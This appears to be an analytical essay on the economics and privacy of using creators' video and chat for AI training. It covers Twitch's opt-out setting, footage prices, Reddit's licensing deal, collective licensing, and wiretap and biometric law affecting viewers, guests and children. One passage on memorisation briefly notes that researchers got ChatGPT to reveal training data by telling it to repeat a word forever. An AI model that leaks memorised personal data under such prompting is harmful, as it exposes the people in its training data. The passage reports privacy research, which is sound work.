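Warren Pandiscia, who is suing Twitch, has streamed for a little over 1,000 hours. The table shows what that much video would earn at the reported prices, before tax and any commission. It also shows what a developer would pay for 50,000 hours, somewhat more than Magne and colleagues used for NitroGen, and for 35 million hours, the amount NVIDIA gathered.

| Price per minute | Income from 1,000 hours | Cost of 50,000 hours | Cost of 35 million hours |
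|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $60,000 | $3 million | $2.1 billion |
| $2 | $120,000 | $6 million | $4.2 billion |
| $4 | $240,000 | $12 million | $8.4 billion |
| $6 | $360,000 | $18 million | $12.6 billion |

One seller's reported income fits the bottom of this range. Brick House Media's *Behind the Curtain • Video Licensing with Dark Media AI founder* describes a man named Jared who had more than 1,000 hours of material and had earned over $70,000 from unused footage. If he sold 1,000 hours, he received about $1.17 a minute. Brick House Media recruits sellers for Troveo, so it presumably chose a success story.

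A typical gaming streamer would probably earn much less. Buyers mainly want unpublished video, and hers has already been public. Twitch has deleted most of it, so that footage is lost unless she kept her own copies. She spends most of the broadcast talking to the camera. The game and the background music belong to other companies, so she may not have the right to sell the recording. Someone who streams hikes or cooking and keeps the original files is in a better position.

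A developer could afford to pay $3 million to $6 million for 50,000 hours of video. About 0.1% of Twitch's streamers, or 5,000 people, would supply that much in one month if each provided 10 hours. Each would receive $600 to $1,200, and at that price far more than one in 1,000 streamers would surely agree. Payment works less well for the largest general video generators, since few companies could spend billions of dollars on footage for one model.

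### Why the price would fall if everyone sold

At $1 a minute, the roughly 50 million hours that Twitch streamers broadcast each month would cost $3 billion, which nobody would pay. A few buyers paid that rate in early 2025 for a small amount of unusual material. MIDiA Research's *Are creators wise to sell their offcuts to AI companies?* also identifies scarcity as key in this market and as the reason drone footage and original animation cost more than ordinary smartphone video.

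Each extra hour of video also improves a model less than the one before. A developer that has 10,000 hours of people playing the same shooting game gains little from another thousand, and would discard much of it as near-duplicates. Streamers in a popular category would therefore be selling nearly identical footage, and the developer could buy from whoever charged least. If the price fell to one cent a minute, a streamer would earn $600 for 1,000 hours.

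Free video lowers the price further, because a company that can scrape footage, or take it from its own subsidiary's users by default, has less reason to buy any. Dan Levitt, who represents online stars at the agency Wasserman, told Bloomberg that licensing would be lucrative for the "next couple years" but that he didn't expect the opportunity to last. He had an interest in saying this, since agents earn more when clients sell quickly, but his prediction is sound for ordinary footage. Rare material should keep its value for longer, because a developer that needs footage of a particular skill, place or language cannot replace it with more of what it already has.

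### Recruiting people to be filmed

Developers can also recruit people and film what they need. The best-known example is Ego4D, which Facebook and a group of universities released in 2021 to improve computer vision from a first-person viewpoint. It contains about 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, who wore cameras while they cooked, gardened, repaired things or played games.

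The researchers obtained informed consent from everyone who wore a camera. Participants could ask questions, withdraw at any time, and review their video and remove parts of it. The universities' ethics committees reviewed the plans where their rules required it. The teams generally either filmed in a controlled setting where everyone present had agreed, or filmed in public and blurred faces and other identifying details.

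This comes much closer to meaningful consent than any platform's setting, mainly because the participants knew when they were recording for a dataset. They could leave the camera off during an argument or a call from the doctor. A streamer whose old videos become training data made those decisions with only her viewers in mind. Withdrawal still has limits because other researchers may already have downloaded the data.

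Meta has also paid people to appear in its Casual Conversations datasets. The first, from 2021, has about 45,000 short videos of 3,011 people in the United States, who gave their own age and gender. The second, from 2023, has about 26,000 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The datasets are mainly meant for testing whether AI systems work equally well for different kinds of people, rather than for training large models. The people in the first dataset came from a group of paid actors Meta had already filmed for research on detecting deepfakes, so a company can use recruited participants for a second purpose if their agreement covers it.

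Recruitment can solve the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, because the developer decides whom to invite. If too few people with a certain accent let Amazon use their streams, Amazon could pay more of them to take part, which would probably improve its captions more than another million hours from everyone else. But recruitment is hard to expand. Ego4D's participants contributed an average of about four hours each, and at that rate, gathering as much video as NVIDIA did would take almost 9 million people.

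### Medal's users and a $500 million offer

Medal lets people record and share short clips of their video gameplay. Like Twitch, it collected a huge amount of gaming video for one purpose and then found another use for it. Its founder, Pim de Witte, offered the data to several AI labs in 2024, and they quickly offered to buy the whole company. He told Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs* that his initial interest in selling came from "not understanding what we were sitting on". OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million, according to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*.

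De Witte turned the offer down and in October 2025 co-founded General Intuition, which uses the clips to train AI agents that can move through physical space. Medal has more than 10 million monthly users, who produce about 2 billion clips a year. General Intuition started with $134 million from investors. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that by June 2026 the company was in talks to raise about $300 million more at a valuation of just over $2 billion.

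The clips are useful partly because Medal can link them to what the player did. In an undated explanation to its users, Medal says it uses uploaded clips, controller overlays and descriptions of actions such as "Player moved forward", but not raw key presses. NitroGen had to recover similar information from pictures of gamepads.

Medal's users did not sell their clips. The company tells them that they own their data and can opt in or out at any time, with "no downsides" if they turn the setting off. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*, a help page updated in October 2026, says that Medal may use a person's clips for research and development while the setting is on. It explains only how to turn the setting off, which strongly suggests that the setting is on by default. If so, Medal's system is opt-out, like Twitch's. The data company Sacra says that Medal's privacy policy also allows it to share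 clips and associated data for AI development and model training.

Medal promises more than Twitch in one respect, because it says that opting out "will remove all of your past data", not just keep it out of future training. It does not say whether removal extends to models that General Intuition has already trained.

In return, users get a free service and better features, such as captions that recognise gaming slang and software that finds the best moment in a clip. OpenAI's reported offer comes to $50 for each of Medal's 10 million monthly users. This overstates what the clips were worth, because a buyer would also have acquired Medal's software, staff and future business, but OpenAI evidently wanted the clips most. If Medal's own founder did not realise how valuable they were, users could hardly have considered their value when they signed up.

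### Who receives the money when a platform sells

Reddit licenses its users' work to an outside developer, Google, and keeps the payment, reportedly about $60 million a year. Reddit counts data licensing as part of its "other revenue", which was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reddit hits 116m users as Google search traffic remains flat*. A year later, the figure was $48 million out of total revenue of $895 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

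Reddit had about 130 million daily users in that quarter. If it split everything Google pays equally among them, each would receive about 46 cents a year. Most people on such a site read far more than they write, so a fairer division would give more to those who post. If one user in ten wrote nearly everything, those people would average about $4.60 a year, and only the most prolific would receive a noticeable amount.

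A similar deal would also pay streamers little. If Amazon paid $60 million a year for Twitch's roughly 600 million hours of video, each hour would earn 10 cents. Someone who streamed 10 hours a month would receive $12 a year, and a full-time streamer at 150 hours a month would receive $180. The same hour could sell for $60 or more in the market for unused footage, which is at least 600 times as much. It is therefore misleading to value everything on a platform at a price from that small, selective market.

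Many creators would recognise Reddit's complaint that AI answers in Google's search results are taking its visitors. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*). *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (Qué!, 2026) reported that the loss of visitors had led the company to debate in July 2026 whether to renew Google's licence. In October, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reported that Reddit also plans to test a version of the site that only people with accounts can read, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

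Reddit can afford to refuse Google's payment, which is about 2% of Reddit's annual revenue of $3.09 billion. It can also withhold all its users' posts at once. A user who objects to the same AI answers can delete only her own posts, and Google would never notice the deletion.

### Is free hosting payment enough?

Critics of unpaid training say that streamers work for years to build an audience, often for little money, and that AI companies take the results for nothing. A platform can reply that streamers make their videos anyway and lose nothing when a model learns from them. But developers paid the creators who sold unused footage, which those creators had also made anyway, so video can be worth money to a buyer even when supplying it costs the seller nothing extra.

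The platforms' most concrete argument is that they host video for free, which is a real benefit, especially for people with few viewers. A stream at 6 megabits a second sends each viewer 2.7 gigabytes an hour. At 10 cents a gigabyte, roughly what cloud companies charge small customers, serving five viewers would cost $1.35 an hour, though Amazon surely pays much less. The $1.35 is more than the 10 cents an hour a Reddit-sized deal would provide, but far less than the $60 to $120 an hour that unused footage fetched. Free hosting could plausibly be worth more than the training data from an ordinary gaming stream, but it is clearly worth less than rare and useful video.

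However, streamers who earn money were already paying for Twitch's hosting through a share of their revenue before Twitch allowed Amazon to train on streams. Twitch keeps 30% to 50% of subscription revenue and at least 45% of net advertising revenue, according to *Opinion 26-A-02 of 18 February 2026* (2026), a study of online video by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. When Twitch added AI training in August 2026, it took something more from these streamers without offering them a larger share in return.

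Platforms can also argue that one person's contribution is negligible. Someone who streams 10 hours a month supplies one five-millionth of Twitch's video, and a model trained without her video would perform just as well. But the same is true of every other streamer, and if all of them were removed, there would be no data. What each person deserves depends on whether one measures the effect of removing her video alone, which is close to zero, or her share of what everyone produced together. The second measure seems fairer, since a company with 100,000 employees still owes each of them wages even though it could manage without any one of them. The payments would still be small. Sending out $12 a year might cost many websites more than it is worth, but Twitch already pays many of its streamers and could add the amount to those payments.

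The promise of shared benefits is more convincing for some models than for others. Better captions or automatic clips help the people whose videos trained the models. A robot that learned to navigate from gaming clips may benefit society, but it offers the players no particular benefit. A video generator could harm the people it learned from. The French authority warned that AI-generated videos take less time and money to make and could divert some of creators' audience and income if people published them on a large scale.

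Live streamers may be safer from AI competition than other creators. Several people told the authority that belonging to a community matters especially on Twitch, which could slow the spread of fully AI-generated content there. Most of the creators it heard from doubted that AI could replace them, but they were successful and had loyal audiences. Beginners might be less confident. Payment for training is an imperfect remedy for this harm because streamers who opt out will face the same AI competitors as those who agree, but will receive no money.

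### What creators can negotiate

Creators have little power to negotiate a better deal. *Online video content creation* (2026), the French authority's summary of its survey, reports that 80% of creators called their bargaining power with platforms weak or very weak. The survey covered only 201 creators, and people in a negotiation tend to think the other side is stronger, but the authority found good reasons to believe them. A creator may depend on a few platforms for most of her income while bringing in very little of theirs, and she can't take her audience with her when she moves. Even famous creators told the authority that the relationship was badly unbalanced.

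About 20% of the creators surveyed had an agent, and 60% of those said the agent gave them no advantage in negotiating with platforms. Agents mostly arrange deals with advertisers. This may explain why the creators who got contracts for AI training made them with outside developers, who needed their permission, rather than with the platforms, whose terms already included it.

The authority reminded platforms that terms they set without negotiation must not be unfair, and that exploiting a dominant position or a creator's economic dependence can break competition law. None of its seven recommendations concerns payment for AI training, but the principle could still apply. The European Commission is examining a version of the question in its investigation of Google and YouTube.

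### Selling alone or together

A creator who sells alone can choose the buyer, set conditions and refuse uses she dislikes. This suits people with large or unusual collections. For someone with 50 hours of ordinary video, negotiating would take more time than the sale was worth, and the developer could easily buy from somebody else.

Collective licensing would let streamers bargain as a group. Musicians have done this for more than a century through collecting societies, which license their members' works, charge radio stations and bars a standard fee, and divide the money. A society for streamers could offer Amazon millions of hours under one contract, with a ban on replicas that covered every member. It could also hire experts to check how Amazon used the video. Troveo and Calliope already pool footage, but they are businesses that profit from sales and don't answer to creators as members.

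The hardest problem would be dividing the money. A radio station can report which songs it played, but a model's output rarely shows which clips it learned from. If the society paid by the hour, people would have a reason to leave a camera running in an empty room. If it paid by audience size, most of the money would go to the most popular creators, whose video may be no more useful for training than anyone else's. Paying for each clip that passes the developer's filters would be fairer, but the developer would have to keep and share records of where its data came from. The society would also need a sound legal basis, because without one, independent sellers who agree on a price may break competition law.

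A society also needs enough members to bargain effectively. If only 1% of streamers joined, Amazon could ignore them and use the other 99%, at least while its default stays on. Collective bargaining therefore depends on the law or the platform giving people a real power to refuse. Some French rights holders are trying to use that power. The Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne notes that they are increasingly opting out of AI uses of their works.

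Some countries solve the membership problem with extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries developed for uses such as broadcasting. Under this system, a society that represents enough creators can also license the works of non-members, unless they opt out. Developers would be able to license nearly all works through one contract, and creators would at least have a claim to payment. But it is still an opt-out system, so a society could license the videos of a streamer who had never heard of it. In late 2024 Spain's government proposed a licence of this kind for AI training. Many artists objected that it would let others give permission on their behalf, and the government withdrew the proposal within about two months.

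## Viewers, guests and children: people on a stream who were never asked

The person who controls a channel also controls its training setting and receives any payment for its video. According to Pandiscia's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Twitch has more than 240 million monthly users, of whom at most 6.9 million go live, so viewers outnumber streamers by more than 30 to one. Viewers' chat messages can become training data because of a setting they don't control, as can the voices and faces of people who join a stream or happen to walk past the camera.

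### One viewer in someone else's chat

A Twitch viewer's opt-out from AI training does not cover what she types in someone else's channel. When people chat in another person's channel, according to the help text that Insider Gaming reproduced, "their opt-out preferences govern if that chat can be used for training", where "their" refers to the channel owner. Suppose a viewer turned the training setting off on the day Twitch announced it, and the next evening typed in a friend's chat that she had missed the last stream because of a chemotherapy appointment. If her friend has never opened the settings page, Amazon may train on that message.

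A viewer's opt-out setting covers what other people write in her channel. If she never streams, it protects only the text and images on her channel page, so opting out does almost nothing for the many people who only watch and chat.

A viewer can't easily avoid the channels that allow training, because Twitch doesn't label them. Even if half of all channels had opted out and she chatted in five picked at random, the chance that all five had opted out would be one in 32. She could ask each streamer, trust the tags some of them have added, or stop chatting.

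One advantage of the rule is that a streamer who opts out protects everyone in the chat, including viewers who have never heard of the setting. If Twitch followed each chat author's own setting and left it on by default, those viewers would lose that protection. Requiring permission from both the author and the channel owner would avoid the problem, and Twitch already has the information it needs to do this.

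### People with no switch at all

PC Gamer's *Twitch hit with class-action lawsuit over Amazon AI training* interpreted the chat rule as also covering a guest's voice. Twitch's text mentions only chat, but the result is the same for a voice because the channel owner's setting covers the whole stream, including everyone who can be heard on it.

Many online games put strangers on a team and connect their microphones, so a player may not know that a teammate is streaming. Two streamers who talk on camera often broadcast the conversation on both channels. If only one has opted out, Amazon may use the other's copy, which includes both streamers' faces and voices.

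| Person | What the stream may contain | Could Twitch ask them? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer who chats | Messages and username | Yes, through their account |
| Streamer on someone else's broadcast | Face and voice | Yes, if Twitch knows which account joined |
| Teammate in a game's voice chat | Voice and player name | Rarely, because Twitch doesn't know who is speaking |
| Friend or relative in the room | Face, voice, private conversation | Only through the streamer |
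| Passer-by in an outdoor stream | Face, perhaps a few words | No |
| Young child | Face, voice, home | Only through a parent |

An opt-in setting for streamers would not change the last column, but it would help because far fewer streams would go into training. If 1% of streamers agreed, a passer-by caught on a random stream would be about 99% less likely to end up in the data than if every channel took part. Nobody would have asked the passers-by who appear on the channels that agreed, however.

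YouTube's setting for allowing outside companies to train on a video requires the agreement of every rights holder YouTube has identified. However, appearing in a video doesn't normally make someone a rights holder. For example, a record company whose song is playing in a café can block the use of a video filmed there, but the customers who appear in it have no say.

### California's rule that everyone must agree

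Part of Pandiscia's unfair competition claim relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law that forbids intercepting the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. His lawyers argue in the complaint that the companies' systems are "incapable of obtaining" that consent because they never ask the viewers.

The Act exempts the parties to a conversation. Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) gives the example of a customer and a pizza chain, either of which may record their call. Twitch has a fair claim to this exemption, because people send messages to its servers knowing that it will pass them on. Amazon's claim is weaker. Pandiscia argues that Amazon is a separate company and that nobody in a Twitch chat is talking to it. If he is right, Twitch could be liable too, because the Act also covers anyone who helps another person to intercept,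 according to the court order in *R.C. v. Sussex Publishers*.

Amazon might reply that it is merely a supplier working for Twitch. Courts disagree about when a supplier counts as an outsider. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains that some judges require evidence that the supplier used the conversation for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it was able to. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that a court applied the second, easier test to Google's call-centre software in February 2025 and rejected the company's argument that it had not trained AI on the calls. The disagreement may hardly matter for Twitch, because training its own models on the chat would make Amazon an outsider under either test, though Pandiscia still has to show that Amazon did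 so.

The closest precedent came from the court where Pandiscia later sued, a day after Twitch announced its setting. Otter.ai sells software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. People who had been in such meetings accused the company of recording them without everyone's consent and training AI on the recordings. Otter replied that it only served the host who had switched the software on. Judge Eumi Lee let the main privacy claims go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter could plausibly be called a third-party eavesdropper because it allegedly used the conversations to develop its own models. The host's permission was therefore not enough to end the case, and a channel owner is in much the same position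 as a host.

Unlike a meeting, a stream is open to anyone. Even in the Otter case, several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). A viewer who types into a public chat expects strangers to read it. The section Pandiscia relies on isn't limited to confidential conversations, unlike the next section of the Act, but a judge may still question what a viewer lost. A teammate who didn't know that anyone was streaming has a better case.

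Timing is probably the bigger problem. Developers normally train on stored files, and if Amazon copied a recording the next morning, it intercepted nothing in transit. Pandiscia points out that Twitch's servers receive and convert every stream while it is live, but the servers have to do that to deliver the video, so a court could easily treat it as part of running the service.

Federal wiretapping law would help viewers less. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, which discusses a lawsuit against another note-taking service, notes that the federal law generally requires only one party's consent. A streamer who opted in could therefore probably consent for the whole chat. Judge Lee let a federal claim against Otter continue, but in January 2026 a court in Illinois dismissed one against the telephone system supplier RingCentral and a dental company that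 used it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

If Pandiscia's reading of California law prevailed, a platform could rarely use whole chats. Even if each of 20 chatters were independently 90% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The platform would have to remove the messages of anyone who didn't agree.

Viewers might not benefit directly if the lawsuit succeeds. The Next Web reports that the proposed class consists of "content creators". Someone who only chats may not count as one, even though the argument depends on the fact that she never agreed.

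### Faces and voices in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give people written notice and get their written release before collecting their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. A voiceprint is a mathematical description of the features that distinguish one person's voice from another's. A streamer's permission cannot satisfy this requirement for other people on the stream.

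In May 2026 six Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Amazon under this law, saying it had trained voice models on their recordings without asking. Their lawyers' complaint, *Rogers v. Amazon Complaint* (Loevy & Loevy, 2026), cites a speech model that Amazon trained on 100,000 hours of public-domain speech. It alleges that the speakers' voiceprints are now part of the models' weights and that Amazon therefore cannot delete one person's voiceprint on request. The plaintiffs want Amazon to destroy or retrain the models.

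The law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. The plaintiffs claim under five of its provisions, so if damages can be added across provisions, as they argue, each person could receive between $5,000 and $25,000. For 1,000 Illinois residents who happened to appear in other people's streams, the total would be $5 million to $25 million.

The argument depends on whether training on speech creates voiceprints, since a recording alone is not a voiceprint. Google and Meta face similar lawsuits, and both have asked judges to dismiss them. Drecksler (2026), in *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits*, reports that Google says the complaint doesn't show that the company extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise.

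That defence is fairly convincing for a speech-to-text model, which has to recover the same words whoever is speaking. It is less convincing for a voice generator, which represents each speaker's voice as a set of numbers so that it can reproduce it. Captioning software can also create a voiceprint if it labels who said what, and Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* advises organisations to check for this feature. In June a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a different Illinois voiceprint case against Meta (Varona, 2026, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*).

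Bystanders may have trouble using the law even when it covers them. An older case against Amazon began partly over Alexa speakers recording whoever else was in the room, according to Legal Newsline. The class that a court certified in November 2025 contains about 1.2 million users of Voice ID, a feature that recognises who is speaking. Amazon has records of those users, but nobody has a list of everyone who talked near someone else's Alexa or walked through a live stream in Chicago.

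### Children

In 2023 Amazon paid American authorities a $25 million penalty for keeping children's Alexa recordings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and privacy law, had said the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable database for training the Alexa algorithm", as Loevy & Loevy quote it. In October 2025 Google paid $8.75 million to settle claims that it had built voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren who used its classroom software, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026).

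The main federal rule on children's online privacy requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information, including video or audio, from a child under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 to cover voiceprints and facial templates, and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Parents must now be able to accept a service without also letting it share their child's information with third parties, unless the service can't work without that sharing. The FTC explained that sharing information to train AI does not fall under this exception, so it requires the parent's separate consent, which a setting turned on by default would not provide.

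For live streaming, the rule has large gaps. It covers services aimed at children and those that actually know a user is under 13. Twitch doesn't admit anyone under 13, so a ten-year-old who gave a false birth date is protected only once Twitch finds out. Twitch could also argue that its parent company isn't a third party. Most importantly, the rule governs information that a service collects from a child, not what an adult posts about one, so it doesn't require Twitch to ask anyone for consent when a father streams with his toddler on his lap.

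By going live, the father agreed to let people watch, but he may not have agreed to training, since he may never have seen the setting for it. If the stream earns money, his interests and the child's may also differ. The child can object only years later, when the recording could already have been used to train several generations of models.

Twitch allows teenagers from 13 to 17 to have their own channels, and the federal rule doesn't protect them. Reports on the setting describe it as on for every account and mention no exception for minors. Brazil's regulator secured more protection for minors from Meta, which agreed to leave users under 18 out of its training for now.

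### What training adds to being seen in public

A person who appears on a public stream loses some privacy whether or not anyone trains a model on the video. Judging how much a training setting helps her requires separating the harms of training from those of the broadcast.

A model can reproduce pieces of its training data. In 2023, researchers at Google and several universities tested this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They took the 350,000 captions whose pictures were most duplicated in the training data and generated 500 images from each. The results included 94 near-exact copies of training images, or about one for every 3,700 captions. More than half of the copied pictures they identified mainly showed a recognisable person.

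The rate is low, and the researchers had the advantage of using the original captions and concentrating on duplicated pictures. An outsider wouldn't have Amazon's captions. However, the same researchers recovered three of 500 unusual pictures from Imagen, a Google model, although each had appeared only once in its training data. Academic tests have also found smaller video generators copying scenes and movements from training clips. There appears to be no published extraction rate for a model trained on live streams.

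These results suggest that people who appear in an ordinary hour of a stream face little risk. The risk would be highest for someone in a clip that thousands of people have re-uploaded, such as a passer-by who fell over on camera. Removing near-duplicates before training, as NVIDIA did, should reduce that risk considerably.

Chat may be riskier than video because a short message is easier for a model to memorise. In 2020, researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and picked out 1,800 passages that it seemed to have memorised. They confirmed 604, about a third of the passages they had selected, but this doesn't measure how much of the training data leaked. The memorised passages included names, telephone numbers and conversations from IRC, the older chat system on which Twitch's chat is based, and some appeared in only one training document. Developers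 have since added protections, but in 2023 researchers still got ChatGPT to output training data, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever.

The dataset can also leak. The Next Web mentions that in July 2026 a hack at Suno, which makes a music generator, exposed scraped training data. A remark that would have disappeared with the recording can also remain in a training corpus for years.

Imitating a person's voice depends much less on whether that person was in the training data. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented a model that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, even if it was not trained on that speaker. Anyone with a clip of a guest talking can supply those three seconds, so opting out of training would not protect the guest. The model did learn from thousands of hours of other people's speech, so each person in the training data contributes a little to a tool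 that can imitate people who were not in it.

AI can also infer things that people never stated. In another 2023 experiment, researchers gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Someone could do the same with a viewer's public chat messages, and might learn where she lives from her remarks about the weather and a late train. Her message about chemotherapy already discloses her treatment. This harm is possible because the messages are public and capable models exist, and it would be the same if Amazon had never trained on them.

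A right to refuse training would mainly protect people who appear on someone else's stream from memorisation, leaks and long-term storage, but it would do little to stop a stranger from cloning their voices.

### What a platform could do

The easiest improvement is for chat. Because every message comes from an account, Twitch could check the author's setting as well as the channel's and drop any message that either excludes. If one chatter in ten had opted out, Amazon would lose roughly a tenth of the messages from the channels it may use. If both settings were opt-in, and 7% of streamers and 7% of chatters agreed independently, less than 0.5% of all messages would remain. That loss would matter for training a model to write chat, but not for training one to caption speech.

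But deleting a message from the chat log doesn't remove it from the video, because streamers read messages aloud and many display the chat on screen. If the friend in the earlier example reads out the news about chemotherapy and wishes the viewer luck, her name and her illness are in the audio. Twitch could cut the minute of video after each excluded message, but in a busy chat this would remove most of the stream.

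A streamer's personal setting could also apply when they appear as a guest. When guests join a broadcast through Twitch's own tools, Twitch could be allowed to use the recording only if everyone's setting permits it. If four people appear and each is 90% likely to have left the switch on, about two thirds of such recordings would remain usable. Under an opt-in system where 7% agree, almost none would be usable, unless friends tend to make the same choice. The rule would not cover guests who call in through another company's app.

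Twitch could try to recognise those guests by voice or face and remove them, but it would first need a voiceprint or face scan of everyone who objected. It would then have to compare every stranger on every stream against that list. In Illinois, this could require written releases from the people it was meant to protect.

Blurring every face avoids that problem, since the software only has to find faces, not identify them. Blurring takes some computing and makes the video much less useful for training a generator, which would learn to draw blurred people. It also has to work on every frame. A passer-by who is visible for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames, and if the software had an independent 1% chance of missing the face in each frame, it would have only a 5% chance of catching all 300. Tracking a face from one frame to the next catches many of the missed ones. The video would still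 contain voices, house numbers and name badges.

Twitch could exclude every channel whose owner is under 18, which would be almost free because it already has their birth dates. Amazon would lose examples of young voices, so its captions might work worse for teenagers, but it could recruit some teenagers with their parents' consent. The exclusion would miss teenagers who lied about their age and every child who appears on an adult's channel. Detection software could find some of them. If 1% of 500,000 monthly hours included a child and the software detected 90% of those, 500 hours with children would still remain in the data each month.

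Collecting less from each stream would work better than collecting everything and trying to clean it. For a game-playing model, leaving out the sound and the camera window removes nearly everyone except the player. Amazon could also skip outdoor streams, but it would lose some of the footage most useful for training a general video generator. These measures don't help with a model meant to generate people talking.

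For those models, limits on the output may protect bystanders as well as famous creators. NVIDIA restricted one speech model, PersonaPlex, to 18 ready-made voices, according to Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), and withheld an earlier audio model because of the risk of impersonation. YouTube may check that a real person has given permission before it makes an avatar of them, according to Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*. Such checks protect even people who have never had an account, because the company has to establish consent when someone requests a person's likeness rather than when that person is filmed. But the checks bind only the company that adopts them, so anyone who wants to imitate a stream guest can use a model without them.
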